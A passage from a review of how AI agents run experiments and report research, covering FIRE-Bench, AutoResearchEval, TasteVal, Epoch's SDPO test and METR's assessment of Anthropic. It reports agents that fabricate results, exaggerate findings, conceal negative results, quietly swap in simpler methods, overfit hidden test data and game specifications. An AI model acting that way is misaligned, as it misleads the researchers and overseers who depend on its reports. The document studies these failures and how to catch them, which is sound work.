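Field data, by contrast, can miss damage that builds up slowly. AI-written changes became the majority at the company only toward the end of the study, with the steepest rise after November 2025. If a poor design takes a year to cause serious problems, a study that ended in April 2026 would have missed them. Better models may repair some of the damage in the meantime. They can also hide it, because a stronger agent may work successfully in a messy code base where its predecessor would have failed.

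Every few months, a team can check its own code for this by giving the same agent the same small requests on the current code base and on a copy from six months earlier. If the agent succeeds less often or needs more steps on the current version, the code has become harder to change, even if the revert share has stayed flat.

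## How agents run experiments and report the results

A wrong research result is harder to notice than a broken program. An agent can make a mistake while planning an experiment, coding it, running it or interpreting the scores, and still produce a paper with a clear question, a table of scores and a confidently stated conclusion.

### Planning the experiment

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) tests whether agents can design experiments that lead to the right conclusion. It gives them questions from 30 published studies of language models and withholds the studies' methods and findings. One question is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end, and lowest when it is in the middle.

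To score a report, a language model split its conclusion into individual claims and compared them with the published ones. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match, and recall is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average score, 46.7 out of 100, followed by Codex with GPT-5 at 41.9. Most of the runs date from August 2025, so current agents may do much better. Scores varied between attempts at the same question. On one question, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three attempts with a standard deviation of 47.1, which fits two perfect scores and a zero.

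Wang and colleagues then traced wrong and missing claims back to the step where the agent made the mistake. The project's website gives the share of errors that arose at each step. The descriptions in the table draw on both the website and the paper's definitions.

| Step | Share of errors | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 73.6% | Using a different method from the published study, or answering a different question |
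| Implementation | 3.0% | Unsound code, such as a script that misreads a model's answers |
| Execution | 5.6% | Running too few samples, stopping before the experiment, or never stopping |
| Analysis | 17.8% | Drawing the wrong conclusion from the data |

Using too few samples explains at most 5.6% of the errors, because that is the share for the whole execution group, which also includes other failures. The share for planning is probably too high. The agents never saw the original methods, so their designs would normally differ from them, and any difference could count as a planning error. The model that sorted the errors also had instructions to look for a planning error before considering an analysis error.

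One of the hardest questions was whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the patient records and added one race label at a time, so that only the label differed. According to Wang and colleagues, all four agents skipped the removal step, and two of them scored zero in every attempt.

However, the paper's appendix reproduces a report on the same question in which an agent says it did remove racial cues from the records. The agent reported no significant differences, although it could use only 182 of GPT-3.5's 500 replies. The report alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent never did what it described, or used a sound design and lost points for disagreeing with the published result.

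An agent can also plan a test that its hypothesis can't fail. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, had eight agents attempt 100 research tasks and kept the files they produced. In one task, GLM-5.2 studied whether research on three related technologies had merged into a single field. It hypothesized that the research had not merged, and would reject this only if more than 50% of the papers combined all three technologies. But its search terms were so narrow that only about 0.67% of the papers matched all of them, so the hypothesis was safe from rejection before the agent began its analysis.

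### Errors in the code

FIRE-Bench scores only conclusions, so a bug that doesn't change the conclusion isn't counted as an error. The low share of implementation errors therefore doesn't mean that the code was correct.

Fei and colleagues found a bug of this kind in a run by Qwen3.7 Max, which compared an AI weather model with a conventional forecast. To calculate the average error, the program divided by the number of latitudes in the data (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240). This made every error too large by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41, so the agent reported 37.9 meters instead of 26.9. Both forecasts' errors were inflated by the same factor, so their ranking was still right and nothing in the report looked odd. The agent had introduced the bug while responding to an error message about mismatched data, when it corrected one part of the formula but not the other.

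In another run, the task was to search for the best of many ways to protect a quantum computer against errors. The agent wrote a genuine search, but the program never used it. By default, the program returned a stored answer, and it would run the search only if someone turned on a setting. A comment in the code explained this, so the agent wasn't hiding anything, but a reader who found the search function could easily have assumed that it had produced the submitted result.

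### When a run takes too long

Training runs are slow, and an agent may treat the delay as a fault to repair. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a system of six agents that generated ideas from published papers and planned experiments. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote and ran the code. Four ideas reached the experiment stage, and three of them failed during implementation or evaluation.

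One of the failed projects involved a world model, a program that predicts how an environment will respond to actions so that another program can plan ahead. The idea was to train the world model and the planner together, so that mistakes in planning would also improve the predictions. The training run hit time limits with only 1% of its steps completed. The agent then rewrote the training script with a simpler, standard method that no longer tested the idea, and described the change as more efficient and in line with cutting-edge research.

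Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, where an agent replaces the planned method with a simpler one partway through the work. It also happened in a second world-model project, which had no time limit. The agent made one error while rebuilding an older system for comparison, then repeatedly simplified the system instead of finding the cause.

Drift is harder to detect than a changed parameter. Suppose the new method in the training comparison runs slowly, and the agent swaps its central component for a standard one. Batch size, learning rate and epochs stay the same, so a script that compares the settings of the two runs finds no difference. The results table still lists the result under the new method's name, so the team may drop a good idea without having tested it.

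The fourth project became a paper reporting serious weaknesses in a method for detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training. It appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Most of its reviewers (one human and three AI systems) rated it a borderline accept.

People did more in these projects than "autonomous" suggests. They ended most of the failed experiments, and they edited the manuscript with Claude Code, partly to tone down its claims. Trehan and Chopra report that the agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures, so without this supervision some of the failed projects might also have become papers. Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models date from 2025.

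Agents can also keep the planned method but run it at a much smaller scale. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, MiniMax M3 trained a vision system to guide a robot that picks objects out of bins. The agent used 12 epochs instead of the original study's 139, and images 64 pixels wide instead of 4,056. The system failed on all 50 test bins, while the published one succeeded 82–91% of the time. MiniMax listed these cuts as reasons for the gap, but still concluded that the experiment had refuted the strong form of the hypothesis, although a test this small could provide very little evidence about it.

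### Interpreting the scores

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods run as planned. In a forecasting task, MiniMax M3 reported an error of 5.95% for a simple model and 48.79% for a neural network, and concluded that complex models weren't necessary. But it had given the simple model earlier values of the quantity being predicted, including the value from one hour before, and had given the neural network none of them. The agent's own analysis then showed that the value from one hour before was the most useful input, yet it had attributed the difference in error to the choice of model.

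Agents also mistake the results of bugs for discoveries. DeepSeek V4 Pro rebuilt a method that estimates the time of day from biological data and tested it on artificial data. The program answered about 11:30 for every sample and was right 16.7% of the time, exactly the rate expected by chance. Such results are a typical sign of a bug, but the agent reported that the method depends on special features of real biological data.

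Sometimes the data are sound but too few to show the effect. In FIRE-Bench, one agent tested how the position of information in a text affects the accuracy of answers. It measured 42.7% accuracy for the middle positions and 45.1% for the last ones, with 1,000 answers in each group. A gap of this size could easily be chance, and it would have taken roughly 3,300 answers per group to make it statistically significant. The agent correctly described the higher accuracy at the end as only a possible effect, though the published study had found a clear one.

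### Writing the report

Even after a sound experiment, an agent can report something that didn't happen. GPT-5-mini tested whether removing half of a small neural network's connections saves energy. Its results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the removal. But its report gave about 596 for the smaller network, because the agent had halved the original number on the assumption that half the connections would use half the energy.

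An agent fabricates when it reports a result or procedure that its own files and logs don't support. In a historical study, DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have checked its findings against a catalog of 44 passages from the original texts. Its code contained no such catalog, only the agent's own scores for 21 features. An automatic grader that didn't compare the report with the code gave the run full marks.

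### Comparing 800 reports with their files

Fei and colleagues designed the AutoResearchEval benchmark to find these mismatches. Of its 100 tasks, 70 are open-ended questions from recent papers, and 30 have a score for the agent to improve. Eight agents each attempted every task once, with a limit of about four hours per attempt. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps. Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns.

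A judging agent based on Claude Opus 5 then examined all 800 runs. It could read the code, logs, data and report, and it could repeat calculations that looked suspicious. On 50 runs that experts had also labeled, it agreed with them on 92.1% of the labels. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since most patterns are absent from most runs. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

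The judge's κ was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, reached 0.53; many failures are visible only in the files.

On average, the judge found 16 of the 45 patterns in each run. These were the most common:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found a serious flaw in its own work but didn't fix it | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated its findings or concealed negative results | 78.1% |
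| Drew a conclusion that its results don't support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that differs from its code | 72.1% |
| Tested a method on its own assumptions or relied on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| Used a measure that doesn't fit the research goal | 68.1% |
| Missed a critical flaw in its final review | 62.8% |
| Left out a critical limitation | 62.2% |
| Noted contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusion | 60.8% |
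| Made claims that nobody can trace to its code or logs | 60.5% |

These percentages are probably too high, because the judge had a quota. Its instructions asked for 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, and a program normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28. After a rejection, the next attempt had to list at least five more problems. This kind of rule makes a judge thorough, but also encourages it to report minor faults as failures.

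The validation figures give some support to this suspicion. If Fei and colleagues calculated accuracy, precision and recall over all the labels together, the judge found only about 10 patterns per run in the 50 runs that experts checked, compared with 16 in the full set. Those 50 runs may have been better than average.

Some patterns also depend on information the agents didn't have. The open-ended tasks didn't specify which quantity the original study had measured, yet the judge could fault an agent for measuring a different one.

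### Fabrication by system

Fabrication varied much more between systems than the other failures did. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which the judge found each kind of failure. A run can appear in more than one column.

| Model (scaffold) | Invented sources or untraceable data | Invented results | Invented procedures or citations in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 17 | 3 | 14 |
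| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 19 | 3 | 27 |
| GLM-5.2 (Claude Code) | 13 | 6 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Claude Code) | 16 | 29 | 39 |
| MiniMax M3 (Claude Code) | 23 | 19 | 42 |
| Qwen3.7 Max (Claude Code) | 25 | 36 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Gemini CLI) | 37 | 23 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini (Codex) | 61 | 6 | 66 |

The two Claude models had the lowest rates of invented results. The judge was also a Claude model, which could have worked in their favor. But a difference between 3 and 36 runs is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a team can avoid much outright fabrication by choosing a different model.

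Using a stronger model doesn't seem to reduce exaggeration much. The judge found exaggerated findings or concealed negative results in 86 of Claude Opus 4.8's runs and 69 of GPT-5-mini's. Checking that every number in a report is real won't catch the more common problem of conclusions that the numbers don't support.

### Whether agents act on their own criticism

In one run, an agent tested whether a simple model predicts the energy demand of heating and cooling systems better than a neural network. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had hardly learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60% is typical. In the review at the end of its report, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. The agent could have retrained the network or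 added a simple baseline with very little work.

In a chemistry simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 similarly reported a "robust" energy difference of about 2.0 kilocalories per mole between two mirror-image forms, compared with zero in a control. In its own review, the model wrote that the control gave zero by construction, so the contrast was partly circular. It also wrote that individual energies varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole and that one run had reversed the direction of the effect. It left all of this out of its conclusion.

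Fei and colleagues conclude from such cases that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the habit of checking claims against findings and revising those the findings don't support. They attribute this to the models rather than the scaffolds, because the same patterns appeared in all eight systems.

The cases show that agents can recognize a fatal flaw and leave the conclusion unchanged, but the evidence about why is much weaker. Every agent had instructions to hedge its conclusion if the evidence was weak, and to reread its report as a skeptical reviewer, name the weakest point and append the criticism. The instructions did not include revising the report after the review. An agent that followed them exactly would record a flaw and stop, and the judge could then count the run under the most common pattern.

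The judge's rules also made this result more likely. The judge had to flag any flaw that an agent had named but not corrected. In most runs, it also had to report at least three problems with the agent's self-review, and only four patterns of that kind were at all common. Fei and colleagues have less confidence in this group of patterns, because judging an agent's reasoning is harder than comparing a report with a file.

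The study also can't separate the effects of the models from those of their scaffolds. Six of the eight models ran in Claude Code, no model ran in more than one scaffold, and all the agents on the open-ended tasks worked from the same kind of prompt. A shared scaffold or prompt could explain the agents' shared failures just as well as a weakness in the models could. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether changing the scaffold would help.

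A simple experiment would be to repeat some of the tasks with an added instruction to correct the report after the review. If most agents then fixed the flaws they had found, the missing instruction would largely explain the failure. The outcome isn't obvious, because asking models to check and revise their work helped only some of them in Vasileva's writing tests.

### Evidence gates

A scaffold can also reject a report until the agent supplies evidence for it. Fei and colleagues suggest a rule of this kind for self-criticism. If an agent writes that its result is uninterpretable, the system would reject the report until the agent changes the result or the claim.

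For the training comparison, such an evidence gate could work like this:

1. The scaffold, not the agent, records every run, with its settings, its final status and its score.
2. The agent must attach the identifier of a run to each score in its report.
3. A script checks that the run exists, that it finished and that the scores match.
4. The script also lists any recorded run that the report leaves out.
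5. If a check fails, the agent gets the report back with the reason.

This gate would have caught GPT-5-mini's 596 picojoules, because no run had produced that number. It would also enforce the team's condition that the agent report every run. It would not have caught MiniMax's unfair forecast, where every number was real, or the world-model project, where the new script would have produced real scores for the wrong method. To catch those problems, someone has to compare the code with the plan. The judge's results suggest that a second model can do some of this if it has the files.

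Requiring a good score instead of evidence can make an agent's results less reliable. In one task with a target score, GLM-5.2 called the scoring service 128 times and kept the settings that did best on the hidden test data. Its classifiers were legitimate, but much of their advantage over the published result came from fitting the test data. A team can prevent this by limiting calls or keeping a second test set that the agent can't access.

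Few research agents face any outside check while they work. In a survey, Ding and colleagues identified nine systems that complete the whole research cycle and use their results to choose the next experiment. Seven only repeat the cycle mechanically. The developers of the eighth claim that it checks its results but offer no outside confirmation. The ninth has an externally validated check, but it predates language-model agents. The survey also mentions ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it assessed the agent's work.

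For some research questions, an agent's answer can be checked without a judge. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) give agents the data and the description of methods from a published social science study, but hide the numbers in its results. The agents write the analysis from scratch, and a program compares their numbers with the hidden ones. This check requires a known answer, so it can show which agents are careful but can't verify a new finding.

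### How human research compares

People also use weak baselines, exaggerate their findings and leave out failed experiments. None of these studies measured how often people do so on the same tasks, so there is no human rate to compare with the 82.5% and the 78.1%. A judge with a quota of 25 problems would also find much to criticize in published papers.

The closest human comparison comes from the reanalyses of 100 published social and behavioral studies, in which independent researchers often got different numbers and sometimes reached a different conclusion. Published findings are therefore an imperfect standard for grading claims, and some of the claims that FIRE-Bench marks as wrong may be right. But the reanalyses reflect honest differences in analysis and don't measure how often people report numbers that no experiment produced.

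For a fair comparison, the same judge would have to examine human papers together with their code, logs and discarded runs. Researchers seldom keep records this complete, but a scaffold can save every command an agent issues. A team that keeps these logs can check an agent's report more closely than most human papers.

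## Deciding what to investigate and when to change course

An agent can run an experiment correctly and report it accurately, yet learn nothing useful because the experiment wasn't worth running. In the training comparison, the team had already decided what to find out. If the team instead asks an agent to find a better way to train its models, the agent has to choose an idea, test it and decide whether to continue. A bad choice can waste weeks of computing time without causing an error in any file.

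### The parts of research judgment

Researchers often call this ability taste, or research judgment. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) defines it as experience-based behavior that changes what a researcher does next. By this definition, an agent that records that a metric is unreliable but keeps optimizing it hasn't shown judgment.

The table divides judgment into five parts, with examples from the search for a better training method.

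| Part | What the agent has to decide |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Whether to work on the training data, the learning rate or a new kind of feedback |
| Choosing the next experiment | Which variant to run first, and at what scale |
| Knowing when evidence is sufficient | Whether a two-point gain in one run is real, and whether one bad run is enough to reject an idea |
| Using criticism | Whether an objection calls for a new experiment or only for different wording |
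| Abandoning a failed approach | When to stop repairing an idea and start on another |

### What a fixed score can test

Many tests of research agents give the agent a score to improve, such as the time it takes to train a model to a set accuracy. The agent changes the code, a program measures the score, and the agent keeps the change if the score has improved.

This is a good test of how well an agent chooses its next experiment, but having a score makes the other decisions much easier. The agent doesn't have to choose the question, and after every run it can see how well an idea is doing. It loses little by abandoning an idea, because it can return to its best version so far. In open-ended research, the agent has to decide what to measure and judge without a score whether its evidence is strong enough.

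Agents still need to judge evidence when their work is scored, because scores vary by chance. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the other models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind the best results all resembled published ones.

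People also make faster progress on such tasks with newer models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot, and it didn't compare either group with people working without a model.

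A fixed score also has to be hard to exploit. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one graphics processor. Claude Fable 5 was the best at both the task and specification gaming, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose.

### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data received by a type of model that works with tables.

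Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, full web access, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could also start subagents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers. People who wrote the original papers then graded the results like conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. The paper on personas got a 2 (reject) and the paper on tables got a 1 (strong reject).

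The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The trouble came later, and Kirgis and colleagues group it into five failure modes:

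- **Poor judgment about the standard for publication.** The agents tested ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and treated the negative results as substantial findings. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of this kind could work.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When reviewers criticized the design of the research, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats.
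- **Ineffective backtracking.** The agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither started over with a different approach, although both could have given the problem to a subagent with a clean context.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
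- **Instruction drift.** The agents acknowledged rules early on and later ignored them. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit.

In Fei and colleagues' study, agents found serious flaws in their own work but didn't fix them. They had not been told to revise their reports after the review, so the study left open whether such an instruction would have led them to fix the flaws. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did revise, in one case through 10 rounds, but their papers still had the same central weaknesses, so an instruction to revise is not enough by itself.

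The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. But they listed the most serious ones, such as the hand-picked data, alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave every complaint similar weight. Both agents also trusted one lenient reviewing tool too much after it recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the experiment didn't include a good paper, so it doesn't show whether that reviewer could recognize poor work or would have rejected any paper.

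### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

A weak scaffold could have caused these failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold made for that model. They kept the same time limit and budget. If the agent stopped early, the system sent it a review of its paper and restarted it.

This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so it had little left for testing its chosen solution at a larger scale or writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. It did improve on the first attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between settings, whereas the Opus agent had relied mainly on artificial changes.

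The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the problem. But it covered only one of the two questions, and the researchers put less work into its scaffold than into the original.

### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a small sample. An agent that could produce an acceptable paper for half of all such questions would still fail on both about a quarter of the time. At the 95% confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. Before the experiment, the median estimate among 12 collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept. If that estimate was right, both papers would fail about half the time.

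The grades could also be biased. The graders knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh on a different approach. Some members of the core team are publicly skeptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the logs. The team disclosed this and released the reviews and many of the logs.

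Anyone can check several of the findings without relying on the graders' opinions, including the page counts, the unspent credits and the hours spent exploring. The agents' own reviewer saw only the finished paper and a review form, and it usually gave a weak reject. Bias might explain why the human graders scored the papers lower than the reviewer did, but it probably doesn't explain why the papers failed.

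Blind review has problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues did not hide who had written the work, because they wanted graders who knew the questions well enough to examine it closely.

A human comparison would have helped more than blinding. No researcher tried to answer either question in six days, so the agents were judged by the standard of a conference paper, which usually takes months. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't simply report that they had found no answer, which may have led them to write about negative results.

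### Inventing a training method

A published invention gives a clearer standard than a reviewer's grade. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one recently invented by humans.

The human method, called SDPO, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, a model learns only whether each attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses text feedback, such as error messages, to give the model much more detail about what went wrong.

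Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to beat a strong existing method, which served as the baseline. Epoch measured how much of SDPO's improvement they recovered:

share recovered = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent that reached 51.5 would recover 15% of the gain.

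GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the share fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline. Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were.

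Results from two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score, but it built its method from a partial copy of SDPO and searched the code base for that name. Its higher score may reflect better judgment, better programming or knowledge of the answer, and the test can't separate these explanations.

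The newer models' results show that knowing a good idea isn't enough. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, a method that works, but gave it up too early, after several bad results. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake and held on to failing projects for too long. Epoch also gave the older Fable 5 the full text of the paper, and the model still didn't match the original score. Some of the shortfall in the main test may therefore come from poor implementation rather than a lack of ideas.

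The standard was also demanding, because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded and most attempts to invent a new training method presumably fail. No human researcher tried to match SDPO with the same computing budget and without reading the paper, so nobody knows how unusual a score of 15% would be for a person.

### Using experiments more efficiently than experts

The strongest evidence of good judgment comes from a test with a fixed score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same eight research tasks, with up to 40 hours on one graphics processor for each task. They keep the real tasks secret but published a similar one, which involves selecting the best training text from a large collection of unfiltered web pages in nine languages.

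To separate judgment from programming skill, the study had the model or expert describe each experiment in words. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always implemented the experiment and reported the results, and the model or expert then chose the next one. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and their best attempt became the standard for that task.

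Jaffe and Sherburn measure how efficiently a model uses computing time with a ratio they call the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed for a given score / hours the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3. A model with this multiplier would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert all 40. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage over the experts is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

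The best models have become much faster at reaching a good result, with their multiplier doubling about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

The experts were still better at judging whether a difference was real. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read closely, the best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, and seldom stopped an experiment early because the idea looked bad.

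Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the submissions by how much they departed from published work. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, and 72% of them combined published components. The lack of new components therefore doesn't distinguish the models from people, who did well on these tasks without them.

### Which experiments agents choose for themselves

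In all three studies, people had already chosen the question. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let the agents choose it. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments at a time, each meant to show whether a direction deserved a larger study. A separate agent then tried to carry out every proposal, and other models judged the results.

Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four strongest models all wrote the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in a team. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper, while the two Claude models stayed closer to it.

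The agents were not very good at picking the best of their own five proposals. Their top choice matched the judges' in 38% of cases, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent wrote first worked about as well as using its ranking, so a team that can run only one of the five has little reason to rely on that ranking.

Kanke didn't compare the models with people, and models made all the judgments, so the study can't show whether people would choose better. People also disagree on such choices. Anthropic built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with the set's preferred answers 77% of the time.

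### Why the results can all be right

The three main studies seem to disagree about how good agents are at research, but they tested different things.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Owen and Bye | Jaffe and Sherburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open research question | Invent a better training method | Raise a score on a given problem |
| Feedback | AI reviews of drafts | Scores from training runs | A score for each submission |
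| Standard | A paper for a leading conference | The gain from a published invention | The best expert attempt with the same budget |
| Best result | 2 out of 6 | 15% of the gain | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |

Newer models account for part of the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved the 2.3 multiplier, while Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 on the TasteVal tasks, close to that of the best experts. So the same model nearly matched the best experts on tasks with a score, but still wrote two papers that experts rejected.

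The separate coding agent doesn't seem to explain the difference either. When Opus 4.8 did both the planning and the programming on the TasteVal tasks, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as before.

The score probably matters more. Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score, so the comparison was unfair to the models. Still, both multipliers fell by about half, as one would expect if the models depended on the score to correct their choices.

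The standards also differ. A good combination of known methods can beat an expert with 40 hours of computing time, but it may not be original enough for a leading conference or effective enough to match SDPO. A team whose problem has a reliable score can therefore leave much more of the search to an agent than a team that still has to work out what to measure.

Teams can bring open questions closer to the first situation by having the agent write down, before each experiment, the score it expects, the smallest difference that would count as real, and the result that would lead it to abandon the idea. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a scaffold that kept Opus 5.0 thinking between experiments, and the model often began to make such predictions and set stopping rules without being asked. It was 1.38 times as efficient with the scaffold as without it, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which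 would mean no improvement.

Someone other than the agent should decide whether it has met these conditions. Kirgis and colleagues' scaffold barred agents from writing their papers for the first 48 hours so that they would explore more ideas, but a subagent could lift the ban if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agent working on personas ended its exploration after five hours. If a person or a fixed program had controlled the ban, the agent would have had to wait, although it might have spent the extra time on the same idea.

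## Arguments for and against building AI research on language models

Research agents do well when a program can score their work and much less well on open questions. People draw very different conclusions from this about the future of AI development, partly because they are arguing about different claims:

- Language models are useful to AI researchers.
- Language models can direct most AI research, which means choosing the questions, planning the experiments and deciding what to do with the results.
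- Systems of this kind can lead to general intelligence. One definition, from the 2025 essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, is AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

Evidence for one claim may be only weak evidence for the others. For example, a model can save researchers months of programming without choosing any research questions. And if language models came to direct most research, the general intelligence they produced might not be a language model.

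Most people in this debate accept that models are useful but disagree about whether they can direct the work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasts observers who expect full automation with others who see AI research tools as a routine extension of existing software.

OpenAI reports "strong progress" toward a model that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may nearly automate it by the end of that year.

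Claude currently "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to a list of concerns about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Extrapolating from this figure assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to automate, but people have probably handed over the easiest ones first.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much models speed up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR examined internal benchmark scores, computing budgets, code output and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times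 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

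This strongly supports the claim that models are useful, but it is much weaker evidence that they can direct research, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish described METR's conclusions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR found AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

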